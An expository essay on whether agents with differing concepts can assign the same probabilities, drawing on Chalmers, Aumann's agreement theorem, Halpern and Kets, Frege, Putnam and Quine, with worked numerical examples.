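# Whether agents with different concepts can agree on probabilities

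## The question and the terms it needs

Two people, or a person and a machine, can sort the world into different kinds of things and still expect much the same to happen. The question is whether two agents could still give the same probabilities to the same claims if their concepts differed so much that no word meant quite the same to both. It belongs to epistemology, which studies knowledge and rational belief, and to the philosophy of language, which studies how words and thoughts come to be about things.

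In 1633 the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo of heresy for holding that the Sun is at the centre of the universe. Pope Urban VIII maintained that the Earth is. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the two men to distinguish two ways of disagreeing, though it mistakenly gives the year as 1663. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models described very different structures for the heavens, but they put the planets in nearly the same places as seen from Earth. Galileo and Urban would have given very close answers if asked how probable a solar eclipse was on a given date. Anyone who measured their disagreement only by such questions would have concluded that they agreed about the solar system.

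Galileo and Urban agreed on most predictions about what an observer would see, but not all, since the cycles of Venus, as Oktar and colleagues note, could favour one theory over the other. They disagreed about what explained these observations. Galileo gave a high probability to the claim that the Sun is at the centre, and Urban gave it a low one. A harder question is whether two agents could agree about both the observations and their explanation and still think in different concepts, and asking it properly requires some vocabulary.

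### Concepts, words and reference

A concept is whatever an agent uses internally to sort things and think about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and sets out a long dispute over whether they are mental representations, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them), or abstract meanings that a thinker grasps. The dispute need not be resolved here, because two agents may have different concepts on any of these views.

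A concept need not match any word. In an example that Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, takes from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a person moving house starts to think in terms of things to sell at a garage sale, a category for which English has no single noun. Shea also distinguishes two things that people often call a "concept". Shea keeps that word for the mental item that stands for birds whenever someone thinks about birds, and uses "conception" for the information stored with it: beliefs about birds, typical examples, images and feelings. The broader sense of "concept" includes both, because a difference in stored information can change how an agent sorts the cases in front of it.

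The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* treats words as the smallest units that have a conventional meaning and can be used alone. By convention, "bachelor" in English means an unmarried man. A child who thinks that all bachelors are young has an odd concept, but the word's meaning in English is unchanged. Theories of meaning differ on whether the child also means something odd by the word.

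Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it picks out. "Barack Obama" refers to one particular man. People can refer to the same thing while thinking of it very differently, so the same reference does not guarantee the same concept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), one speaker thinks of David Cameron as the prime minister who called for a referendum on Brexit, while Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband. A single thinker can also have two concepts of one object. In Shea's account, Babylonian astronomers had one concept of a star that rises in the morning and another of a star that rises in the evening, and did not realise that both were concepts of Venus.

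### Sentences, propositions and credences

A sentence is a string of words, and a proposition is what somebody claims by uttering it. Propositions can be true or false, and they are what people believe or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) describes Smith, who looks out of a window in London and comes to believe that it is raining. Ramirez wakes up in Madrid and, because of yesterday's weather report, also thinks "It is raining", though the sun is shining. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot believe the same proposition. Different sentences can also express the same proposition, as "It is raining" and "Está lloviendo" do when said in the same place at the same moment.

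The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* follows the usual practice of assigning probabilities to propositions and identifying each proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. The proposition that it is raining in Madrid at noon is then the set of possible situations in which it is raining in Madrid at noon. This definition does not specify how anyone thinks of rain, which makes it useful for comparing agents with different concepts. But critics can object that it may leave out the part of thought that matters.

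A credence is the strength of an agent's belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. An agent's credences in a set of possibilities should sum to 1 if the possibilities exclude one another and leave nothing out. The credence in a proposition should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities in which it is true.

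A conditional probability is the probability an agent gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true. A driver may give 0.2 to a traffic jam, and 0.6 to a traffic jam supposing that it rains. Writing Cr for credence, the standard formula is

Cr(X | E) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not zero.

Two people can agree on the probability of each claim and still disagree on conditional probabilities. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear a source argue that humans are changing the climate. One assumes that what the source says tends to be true, the other that it tends to be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both start with a credence of 0.5 that humans are changing the climate and 0.5 that the source will argue for it. The trusting listener gives 0.4 to both being the case together, and the distrustful one gives 0.1. Dividing each by 0.5, as the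 formula requires, gives their credences that humans are changing the climate after they hear the source, which are 0.8 and 0.2. Agreement on probabilities therefore has to cover combinations of claims as well as single claims. Agreement on conditional probabilities then follows from the formula.

The last two terms come from modelling. An observable is a quantity whose value agents can read off their input, such as the apparent size of a star. A hidden variable is an unobserved quantity in an agent's model that explains what agents observe, such as the star's distance. Stars keep the same apparent size all year. Earth-centred astronomers expected this because a central Earth never gets nearer to the stars, and Sun-centred astronomers expected it because they thought the stars were too far away for the Earth's motion to make a visible difference.

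### Differences in judgment and differences in representation

Oktar and colleagues call a difference in judgment "divergence" and a difference in representation "misalignment". Divergence is a distance between credences. For the claim S that the Sun is at the centre, it is |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|, where P_G is Galileo's probability and P_U is Urban's. If we again invent numbers and say Galileo's was 0.95 and Urban's 0.05, the divergence was 0.9.

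Misalignment is harder to measure. Researchers usually ask each person how similar various pairs of items are and check how well one person's answers correlate with another's. The political psychologist Mark Brandt, for instance, had people judge how political concepts such as gay rights and gun ownership go together and compared the patterns across people. This method measures only the relations among the items, so it misses a case in which red looks to one person as green looks to another, as long as both find red closer to purple than to green. It also requires many answers, even though a single one may be enough to show a divergence.

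Two people can agree on either of the two measures while differing on the other. *Dimensions of Disagreement* uses the example of the statement that vaccines should be mandatory, with a probability of 0.8 standing for belief and 0.2 for disbelief. The measured part of each person's representation is their belief about whether science or corporate profit drives vaccine research.

| | Same judgment | Different judgment |
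|---|---|---|
| **Same belief about what drives vaccine research** | Both say science; both give 0.8 | Both say science; one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2, because only one trusts the institutions |
| **Different belief about what drives vaccine research** | One says science, the other profit; each trusts the institutions concerned, and both give 0.8 | One says science and gives 0.8; the other says profit and gives 0.2 |

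Only the top right and bottom left cells need explaining, and trust explains both. People's views on mandates depend not only on where they believe vaccines come from, but also on how dangerous they think the diseases are, how much weight they give to autonomy, and how far they trust the institutions involved. If a researcher measures one of these factors and finds that people match, they may still differ on another and reach different judgments as a result. People who differ on the measured factor may still reach the same judgment, because other factors offset the difference.

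Incomplete measurement can explain why agents who seem to share a representation reach different judgments, but it doesn't fully explain why agents with different representations reach the same one. Oktar and colleagues consider the limit at which a researcher measures everything that bears on the judgment. At that limit, two agents with the same representation will reach the same judgment if they also reason in similar ways. But two agents with different representations may still reach the same judgment, as the astronomers did over eclipses. At the opposite extreme, where the researcher measures only one component and that component is the judgment itself, the measures of representation and judgment coincide.

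This supports the idea that agents with different concepts can agree, but less than it first seems to, because a "representation" in this sense includes beliefs as well as concepts. The two people in the bottom left cell both give 0.8 to mandates, but they would disagree if asked whether profit drives vaccine research. Galileo and Urban would likewise disagree if asked about the centre of the universe instead of eclipses. In both cases the difference in representation is at least partly a difference in credence about something else. Neither case shows two agents who agree on every claim they can both consider and differ only in their concepts.

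Differences in concepts are common. An earlier draft of the paper, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues' *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023), reports work by Marti and colleagues, who collected similarity ratings and feature judgments for familiar animals and politicians. Their analysis suggested that even simple concepts have between 10 and 30 variants in the population. People tended to assume, wrongly, that others shared their own variant. People also seem to treat disagreement as more than a difference in credences. *Disagreement judgements capture more than differences in beliefs*, a modelling study with a sample of 238, tested whether judgments that two people disagree track only the gap between their beliefs and, as its title indicates, found that they do not.

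### Three kinds of agreement

When two agents "agree", they may give the same probability to the same sentence, give the same probability to the same proposition, or mean the same thing by their words. These senses are easy to confuse because people who share a language and a background usually agree in all three if they agree in one.

Two people can give a sentence the same probability without agreeing on anything, because they may mean different things by it. Suppose that two friends both give 0.9 to "Boris likes to party", but one means Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, and the other means an acquaintance of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair to show how one name can have several bearers.

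Two agents can agree on the probability of a proposition without sharing a sentence that expresses it. For example, a forecaster who speaks only Spanish and another who speaks only English can both give a probability of 0.7 to rain in Madrid at noon tomorrow.

People can mean the same thing by a word and still disagree outright. Oktar and colleagues begin their paper with Deniz, who believes that vaccines are safe, and Sade, who does not. We have no reason to think they use the word "vaccine" differently, and if they did, they might not be contradicting each other.

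The thesis to test is that two agents can give the same credences, including conditional credences, to the same wide range of propositions even though no word means quite the same to both. The example of the two forecasters does not establish this, because although they speak different languages, each word one of them uses has a counterpart in the other's language with much the same meaning, and a dictionary would let them translate. The thesis concerns agents for whom no exact dictionary exists.

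One of Shea's examples, which goes back to the philosopher Tyler Burge, comes closer. A patient thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles, and a doctor knows that it is an inflammation of the joints. Both might give a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the patient has arthritis in the knuckles. If the meaning of "arthritis" is the disease it refers to, the patient and doctor mean the same thing by it, and the case is not an instance of the thesis. If its meaning includes the inferences each would draw, they mean different things, since the patient is ready to find arthritis in a thigh and the doctor is not. But a theory that assigns them different meanings for this reason may also assign them different propositions, in which case their probabilities of 0.9 are for different claims. The thesis therefore requires an account on which the patient and doctor mean different things by "arthritis"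 but assign their probabilities to the same proposition.

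## When two probabilities concern the same proposition

Whether the patient and the doctor agree about the patient's knuckles depends on whether credences are about sentences, sets of possible situations, or ways of thinking of a situation. The Spanish-speaking and English-speaking forecasters have no credences in common if credences are about sentences, but they agree about the rain if credences are about sets of possible situations. If credences are about ways of thinking, agents with different concepts may have few to compare.

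### Why reference is not enough

In *Probability and Propositions*, David Chalmers tests these answers by asking which of them fits Bayesian reasoning. Under the Bayesian rule for learning, an agent that learns E should set its new credence in H to its old conditional credence in H given E. Chalmers argues that this rule conflicts with referentialism, the view that what someone believes about an object depends only on which object it is and which property they ascribe to it. If "Jekyll" and "Hyde" name one man, a referentialist holds that "Jekyll is ill" and "Hyde is ill" express the same belief.

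In Chalmers's main case, Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has property P but not whether he has property Q. One in ten people with P have schizophrenia, and nine in ten people with both P and Q have it. Utterson's credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is therefore 0.1, and his credence on the supposition that Jekyll has Q is 0.9. He then observes that Mr Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson has no evidence of this. If referentialism is true, Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has Q, and the Bayesian rule requires him to raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9, which he plainly should not do.

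In another case, Bayesian reasoning works well, but referentialism implies that there was no uncertainty to resolve. In the 1980s someone using the name Wanda Tinasky wrote comic letters to Californian newspapers. Many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, but in 1998 the English professor Don Foster found that the letters closely resembled the writings of a poet named Tom Hawkins. Chalmers supposes that Foster initially gave each man a probability of 0.5, and that the resemblance had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if not. Foster should then raise his probability for Hawkins to 0.99. But if Tinasky was in fact Hawkins, a referentialist must treat "Tinasky is Hawkins" as the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky", of which Foster was certain from the start.

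A referentialist can reply that Bayesian theory describes ideal reasoners. It already requires them to give probability 1 to every logical truth, which real people fail to do. Perhaps an ideal reasoner would also know every true identity, and Utterson merely falls short of the ideal in this way too. Chalmers answers that Utterson's reasoning is faultless and that he lacks information. The proposed ideal reasoner would also have no uncertainty, and so no use for probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone could introduce the name "Fred" for the truth-value of any statement, and a reasoner who knew every true identity would know whether Fred is truth, and therefore whether the statement is true.

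The referentialist does better to say that people believe propositions under "guises". Utterson then has different credences in the same proposition under its Jekyll and Hyde guises. Chalmers objects that this gives Utterson a separate set of probabilities for each guise, with no rule for how evidence under one should affect credences under another. The referentialist could fix this by assigning a single set of probabilities to guise-proposition pairs. But then credences are about the pairs, and reference alone no longer determines what they are about. Chalmers leaves room for a compromise in which beliefs have more than one kind of object, some of them referential.

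A referentialist might instead attach the probabilities to sentences, but this raises three difficulties. First, the right sentence may not exist in a given language. Chalmers gives the case of Max, a German speaker who wonders whether N1 is N2, where both names refer to the same person. If English has only one name for that person, no English sentence expresses Max's question. Second, a thinker doesn't always have a sentence in mind. Someone in a hall of mirrors who knows that the room holds three red balls can look at one reflection on the left and one on the right, and give a probability of about one third to their being the same ball, without putting the thought into words. Third, sentences alone don't explain why rain in Madrid cannot be more probable than rain in Spain. Sets of situations do explain this, because every situation with rain in Madrid is also one with rain in Spain.

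Chalmers's own answer keeps the sets but changes how a thought is matched to one. Each possibility is a possible world together with who and when the thinker is in it. It is described completely, but without ordinary names or words such as "water" whose reference depends on hidden facts. A sentence's primary intension, as Chalmers calls it, is the set of possibilities for which the thinker should give the sentence credence 1 on the supposition that the description is true. Given a description in which the letters trace back to Hawkins, Foster should accept "Tinasky is Hawkins", and given one in which they trace back to Pynchon, he should reject it. He should accept "Tinasky is Tinasky" either way, so the two sentences have different sets and can have different probabilities.

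The description has to include the thinker's own position because someone could know every objective fact and still be uncertain. Chalmers imagines a man in a perfectly symmetrical universe who sees himself and an identical twin on a screen, names them Alpha and Beta, and cannot tell which he is. He assigns a probability of 0.5 to "I am Alpha" even though he knows exactly what his world is like.

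A proposition can thus remain a set of possible situations, as long as the set reflects how the thinker would judge each one. The method assumes that a complete neutral description would settle the truth of every claim. Chalmers thinks there are good reasons to accept this, but does not argue for it in the paper.

When two people each give 0.9 to "I am hungry", their thoughts have the same primary intension, but they have not agreed about anything, because each is thinking about themselves. Chalmers therefore combines primary intensions with the things referred to, in what he calls enriched propositions. If agreement required both the primary intension and the referent to match, agents with different concepts would seldom agree. A less demanding test is to describe the possible situations in terms both agents understand and compare their credences in those situations.

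### Two meanings of "red"

Suppose shades of colour lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and a hidden card's shade is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Ann calls shades above 60 "red", and Bob calls shades above 50 "red". They give the same probability to every range of shades, such as 0.1 to the range from 50 to 60. But when asked how probable it is that the card is red, Ann says 0.4 and Bob says 0.5. Their answers differ because they use "it is red" to express different propositions, not because they disagree about the card.

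Suppose Bob instead calls shades below 40 "red". He and Ann then both say 0.4 and seem to agree, although there is no shade that both would call red.

Conditional probabilities show the difference. The table gives each speaker's credence in "it is red" given that the shade is in a particular range.

| Range of shades | Probability of the range, for both | Ann ("red" is above 60) | Bob ("red" is above 50) | Bob ("red" is below 40) |
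|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 to 50 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall credence in "it is red"** | | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The bottom row follows from the rows above it:

Cr("it is red") = the sum, over all the ranges, of Cr("it is red" | range) × Cr(range).

In each product, the conditional credence reflects how the speaker uses the word, and the credence in the range reflects what they expect of the card. The overall figure depends on both, so Bob could also arrive at 0.5 if he used "red" exactly as Ann does but thought high shades more likely than she does. To tell whether he differed from her in his language or in his expectations, we would have to ask about the ranges.

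This test relies on Ann and Bob understanding "above 60" in the same way. If the Bob who calls low shades "red" also read the scale backwards and called shades below 40 "above 60", all his answers would match Ann's, including the conditional ones.

Differences like the one between 50 and 60 arise easily. Klein and Kracht, in *Notes on Disagreement*, treat the meaning of a colour word as an interval of wavelengths and consider a learner who widens the interval just enough to include each new example. Two children can follow this procedure perfectly and hear only correct uses of "red", yet end up with different intervals because they saw different examples.

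Klein and Kracht also describe how a shared verdict can hide a difference in meaning. John says that peak oil, the year of highest world production, happened in 2006. Marcus objects that the figures for 2008 are higher. They discover that John was counting only conventional oil, while Marcus's figures included other liquids. If Marcus had instead replied that peak oil certainly didn't happen in 2008, John would have agreed, and neither would have noticed that the figures counted against Marcus's claim in his own sense of "oil". Similarly, Ann and Bob have a reason to ask what "red" means if one says 0.4 and the other 0.5, but not if both say 0.4.

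### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot "agree to disagree" about a probability. The open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls the two people "like-minded", meaning that they share a common prior: before receiving any information, they agree on the probability of every possible state of the world. Each then receives some information, which may differ from the other's, and updates by conditional probability. Suppose one ends up with probability p for an event E and the other with probability q, and these numbers are common knowledge, which means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Then, by Aumann's theorem, p = q.

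The proof starts with M, the smallest set of states that the two people commonly know to contain the actual one. In every state in M, the first person's information leads them to assign E probability p. The prior probability of E given M is an average of these probabilities, so it must also be p. The same reasoning applied to the second person shows that it must be q. Since both people have the same prior, and M and E are the same in both cases, p and q must be equal.

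Two people who share a prior and a language can still give a proposition different probabilities if those probabilities are not common knowledge. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) illustrates this with three equally likely states. In state 1 both players receive a signal, in state 2 only player 1 does, and in state 3 only player 2 does. A claim p is true in states 1 and 2. Suppose the actual state is 1. Player 1 can rule out state 3 and gives p probability 1. Player 2 can rule out only state 2 and gives p probability 1/2. Both received the signal, but player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 did, and so does not know player 2's probability. If player 1 announces a probability of 1, player 2 can rule out state 3, where player 1 would have announced 0, and also gives p probability 1. The textbook has a case in which both people know that they disagree, but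 their disagreement is not common knowledge.

Economists have found the theorem paradoxical because people trade shares a great deal, and those who trade seem to have common knowledge that they disagree about what the shares are worth. One well-known explanation is that traders start from different priors. Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets offer another explanation, that people may interpret the same words differently.

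### Agreeing to disagree by meaning different things

The proof of Aumann's theorem assumes that both probabilities concern the same event E. Halpern and Kets drop this assumption by giving each agent its own interpretation of a common language. Their models have the form

M = (Ω, (Π_i), (P_i), (π_i)),

where Ω is the set of possible states, shared by all the agents. For each agent i, Π_i divides the states into groups that i's information cannot tell apart, P_i gives i's probabilities in each state, and π_i specifies which basic sentences are true in each state as i understands them. Standard models have a single π for everybody.

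Their simplest example has one state and one sentence, which is true under player 1's interpretation and false under player 2's. Because there is only one state, the players share a prior and know all the facts. If each also knows how the other uses the sentence, they have a common belief that player 1 gives it probability 1 and player 2 gives it probability 0. They therefore agree to disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out for players who interpret sentences the same way.

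Ann and Bob fit the same set-up. The states are the shades, which Ann and Bob both consider equally likely, and neither has any further information. If they know how each other uses "red", it can be common knowledge that Ann gives "it is red" a probability of 0.4 and Bob gives it 0.5.

Halpern and Kets also show that such disagreement has a limit. Suppose that two agents share a prior, and that the states in which they interpret a sentence differently have a total prior probability of at most ε. Then they cannot have a common belief that their probabilities for the sentence differ by more than ε. When Ann's "red" starts at 60 and Bob's at 50, they interpret "it is red" differently only between 50 and 60. That range has probability 0.1, and their credences differ by exactly 0.1. But similar probabilities are weak evidence that agents use a word in the same way. When Bob calls low shades "red",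 he and Ann interpret the sentence differently over ranges with a total probability of 0.8, yet their credences are the same.

Agents may also fail to realise that their interpretations differ. Halpern and Kets model this by having each agent calculate the other's probabilities using its own interpretation of the words. If Ann reasons this way, she expects Bob to say 0.4. She will be surprised if he says 0.5, but will notice nothing odd if he is someone who calls low shades "red".

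Halpern and Kets prove that if the agents do understand their differences, share a prior and have a common belief that they have all received a certain signal, they will give the same probability to every event but may give different probabilities to the same sentence. This comes close to the thesis that agents who mean different things by their words can agree on every proposition. However, the model assumes that all the agents draw their events from one set of states, so it doesn't cover agents whose concepts differ so much that they wouldn't recognise the same possibilities.

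Within the model, translation is always possible. *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) replaces each basic sentence p with a separate sentence for each agent i, read as "i's interpretation of p". Everyone can then interpret the enlarged language in the same way. John and Marcus can do this in ordinary English by saying "peak oil in your sense".

Differences in interpretation can't account for every disagreement. In another example from the 2012 paper, player 1 knows whether a claim p is true, while players 2 and 3 have no information and give it probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. Players 2 and 3 must have different priors, even if they also understand p differently. Both are certain that p is true exactly when player 1 believes it, so player 2 must give 2/3 to "player 1 believes p", and player 3 must give it 3/4. What player 1 believes does not depend on how the other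 two understand p, so these are two probabilities for the same event, which a common prior can't produce.

Conversely, Halpern and Kets prove that any model in which agents share a prior but interpret words differently has an equivalent in which they interpret words alike but start from different priors. The same sentences hold in both models. Someone who knows only which sentences hold, including sentences about what the agents believe, can therefore always interpret a difference in meaning as a difference in opinion. To tell the two apart, an observer needs further information, such as the ranges of shades that Ann and Bob both understand.

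### Whether ordinary statements are precise enough

In these models each agent assigns one definite meaning to every sentence, and Halpern and Kets note that no agent is unsure which meaning is right. Some critics of Bayesian epistemology object that ordinary statements are rarely so definite. Someone who asks whether there is water in the fridge is not asking about the water in an eggplant's cells. Someone who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether extinction includes our descendants being genetically engineered into a different species, or everyone being frozen for later revival. The critics hold that there is then no fact about what the speaker meant, and so no definite proposition for a credence to be about. They prefer to assess whole models by how close they are to the truth, and to use Bayesian reasoning only when the hypotheses are already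 precise.

Defenders of credences can treat the meaning of a statement as a hidden variable. A listener spreads probability over the possible readings of "extinct", works out how probable the statement is on each reading, and takes the weighted average. This works even if knowing every physical fact would leave some uncertainty about the reading. Similarly, a Bayesian who estimates the temperature of an ideal gas from the velocities of all its particles gets a very narrow range of values rather than a single value, even though the simple model contains nothing else to learn. Defenders also deny that an approximate statement is only partly true. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off they might be.

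Another reply is that the language people speak differs from the one they think in. A sentence one person says to another may depend heavily on context, but each of them could in principle restate it in terms of possibilities that don't depend on context, and probabilities apply to those possibilities. Someone who gives this reply can still concede to the critics that some thoughts are neither simply true nor simply false. An agent that can think about the truth of its own thoughts can form the thought "this thought is false", and one way to handle such thoughts is to allow degrees of truth.

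The critics answer that vagueness differs from uncertainty, and that only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 0.85 to "The Earth is a sphere", because it is mostly true but "sphere" is vague, and 1 to "All points on the surface of a sphere are equally far from its centre", which is exactly true. The laws of probability then require them to give at least 0.85 to the claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which is false because the Earth has mountains.

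The hidden-variable account can avoid this result. Suppose the listener gives 0.85 to a loose reading of "sphere" and 0.15 to a strict one. The Earth is a sphere only on the loose reading, and points on a sphere must be exactly equidistant from its centre only on the strict one. No reading makes both statements true, so the listener need not accept the false conclusion. The drawback is that the listener now gives only 0.15 to what looks like the definition of a sphere.

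The critics seem right that vagueness is not ordinary uncertainty. If Ann's use of "red" has no sharp boundary, she may see that the shade is 58, have nothing more to find out about the card, and still be inclined to give "it is red" a probability of 0.5. Chalmers allows for this, since on his account a complete description of a world may leave a sentence with a probability between 0 and 1. Ann's column in the table would then rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at 60, and she and Bob could still compare columns. This would not affect their agreement about ranges of shades.

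The objection is stronger where there is no such scale. Two people can compare their credences that humanity will be frozen, or engineered into another species, but "frozen" and "species" also have unclear cases. They can keep dividing the possibilities until the remaining unclear cases are too improbable to matter to either of them, and then find out whether they agree to that degree of precision.

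## Arguments that words can differ in reference while every sentence keeps its probability

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined two beings who see space differently but never discover the difference. They perceive relations such as whether three points lie on one line or four points lie on one plane, but not length or angle. What looks like a point to one looks like a plane to the other, and vice versa. Frege held that they could discuss geometry without misunderstanding because they would accept the same theorems.

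Their agreement rests on a symmetry in projective geometry, which studies the properties that a figure keeps when someone projects it from a point onto a surface, as a slide projector does with a picture. Lengths and angles can change in the process, but points on one line stay on one line. In the projective geometry of space, anyone who takes a theorem and exchanges the words "point" and "plane" throughout gets another theorem. Mathematicians call this duality. For example:

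- Any three points that do not all lie on one line lie together on exactly one plane.
- Any three planes that do not all pass through one line pass together through exactly one point.

Two walls and the floor of a room, for example, meet at one corner. The three long sides of a triangular prism have no corner in common, but projective geometry adds "points at infinity", where parallel lines meet, and the planes of the three sides share one of those. The axioms also come in dual pairs, so exchanging "point" and "plane" throughout the proof of a theorem produces a proof of its dual.

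Frege concluded that the meaning of "point" cannot be the way points look to somebody. Nobody can compare one being's view of space with the other's, yet the word means something objective to both. So Frege's beings may use "point" to refer to the same things, even though those things look different to them. But duality also allows them to differ in reference. If one of them used "point" for planes and "plane" for points, the two would still accept the same theorems.

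This trick works only where the subject matter is symmetrical. In school geometry, any two points have a line in common but two parallel planes don't, so a speaker who had swapped the words "point" and "plane" would reject the sentence "Any two points have a line in common". Theorems are also a special case, because an ideal reasoner gives them all probability 1. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam found a construction that needs no symmetry and also works for uncertain claims.

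### A world with two lamps

Suppose the world contains only a left lamp and a right lamp, and a language has one name, "Pip", and one predicate, "glows". On the plain reading, "Pip" refers to the left lamp and "glows" applies to whatever glows.

A second reading swaps the lamps, connecting a word with the right lamp wherever the plain reading connects it with the left, and vice versa. "Pip" now refers to the right lamp, and "glows" applies to a lamp exactly when the other lamp glows.

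There are four possible situations, to which the table gives invented credences.

| Situation | Credence | "Glows" applies to (plain reading) | "Glows" applies to (swapped reading) | "Pip glows" (plain: Pip is the left lamp) | "Pip glows" (swapped: Pip is the right lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lamps glow | 0.4 | both | both | true | true |
| Only the left lamp glows | 0.3 | left | right | true | true |
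| Only the right lamp glows | 0.2 | right | left | false | false |
| Neither lamp glows | 0.1 | neither | neither | false | false |

"Pip glows" is true in the same two situations on both readings, so its probability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 on both. The two readings would also match if the situations had other probabilities. If a proposition is the set of situations in which a claim is true, the sentence expresses the same proposition on both readings, and any probability function gives a proposition only one value. But the name refers to a different lamp on each reading, and the predicate stands for a different property.

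This result requires both changes. If "Pip" referred to the right lamp while "glows" kept its plain meaning, the sentence would be true whenever the right lamp glows, and its probability would be 0.6. Changing only the predicate also gives 0.6.

Other sentences and conditional probabilities don't reveal the swap either. "Something glows" has a probability of 0.9 on both readings, and the probability of "Pip glows" given that something glows is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, on both. Adding vocabulary doesn't reveal the swap either. If the language gains the predicate "is on the left", the swapped reading applies it to the lamp on the right, so "Pip is on the left" remains true.

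The Bob who calls low shades "red" and reads the scale backwards also gives all the same answers as Ann, but for a different reason. His "it is red" and hers express different propositions that happen to be equally probable. If they turned the card over and saw a shade of 80, Ann would call it red and Bob would not. By contrast, two people who used the plain and swapped readings would still agree after looking at the lamps.

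If a proposition includes the objects it is about, as Chalmers's enriched propositions do, then the two readings of "Pip glows" express different propositions. Their probabilities still match, because in no possible situation is one true and the other false.

### Putnam's theorem and Quine's proxy functions

Putnam states the general result in the Appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An interpretation, in his sense, determines what each predicate applies to in each possible world. If, under an interpretation I, at least one predicate applies to some things but not to everything in at least one world, then there is a different interpretation J under which the same sentences are true in each possible world as under I.

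The proof generalises the swap. For each world, choose a permutation h of its objects, which is a rule that sends every object to an object, never sends two to the same one, and leaves none out. If a name refers to x under I, let it refer to h(x) under J. If a predicate applies to x under I, let it apply to h(x) under J, and treat relations such as "is heavier than" in the same way, pair by pair. For a name n that refers to x under I, and a predicate F, it follows that

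"n is F" is true under J ⇔ F applies to h(x) under J ⇔ F applies to x under I ⇔ "n is F" is true under I.

Sentences that combine others with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth-values because their parts do. Sentences about every object or some object keep theirs because h maps exactly one object to each object. The condition on I ensures that J differs from I, because h can swap an object to which some predicate applies with one to which it doesn't.

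Putnam's own example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He defines two terms, "cat*" and "mat*", which apply to different things depending on what the world is like.

| What the world is like | "Cat*" applies to | "Mat*" applies to | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
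| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false, as no cherry is on a quark |

"A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. Our world is of the kind in the top row, so someone here who meant cat* by "cat" would refer to cherries. That person would still give "A cat is on a mat" the same probability as everyone else. These definitions reinterpret a single sentence, whereas the theorem reinterprets a whole language at once.

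The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar argument using what he called proxy functions. A proxy function replaces each object with another, one for one, and adjusts the predicates to match. A course handout on Quine, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), uses the example "Harry is tall". Its function replaces each object with the rest of the world, so "Harry" refers to the whole world except Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that is the whole world except one tall thing. The sentence "Harry is tall" keeps its truth-value.

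Reynolds (1994) objects in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* that proxy functions do not preserve the relations between language and experience, although Quine claims they do. It seems relevant that people say "Harry" when they see Harry, and not when they see everything else. But Quine ties experience to whole observation sentences, such as "There's Harry", and people will still utter those sentences on the same occasions after a proxy function reinterprets the words. Reynolds's objection therefore needs a link between a single word and a thing, and the obvious candidate is causation.

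### Whether causal contact fixes reference

On a causal theory, a word refers to the thing at the start of the causal chain that leads to its use. "Pip" refers to the left lamp because somebody saw the left lamp and named it. "Cat" doesn't refer to cherries because cherries play no part in causing people to say "cat".

Putnam replies that this account is just more theory. To state it, we have to add a sentence such as "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" to the sentences we believe, and a permutation can reinterpret that sentence along with the others. Suppose J exchanges cats with cherries. "Cats" then refers to cherries, and "cause" refers to a substitute relation. A cherry bears this relation to a speaker's saying "cat" whenever the cat exchanged with that cherry caused the speaker to say it. The sentence about causes is still true under J, so adding it does not rule J out.

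Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that this reply mistakes what a causal theorist requires. Whatever "cat" refers to must in fact cause people to say "cat". It is not enough for the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" to be true on some interpretation. Cherries don't cause people to say "cat", so J fails the requirement even though it makes the sentence true.

Putnam can ask what the words "in fact cause" refer to. If the causal theorist answers by describing the causal constraint again, Putnam can ask the same about the words in that answer. Lewis, who credits the point to the philosopher Michael Devitt, concedes that the causal theorist cannot win an argument under these rules, which favour the sceptic. But he denies that the causal theorist is therefore wrong. The constraint may hold, and it may fix what the words describing it refer to.

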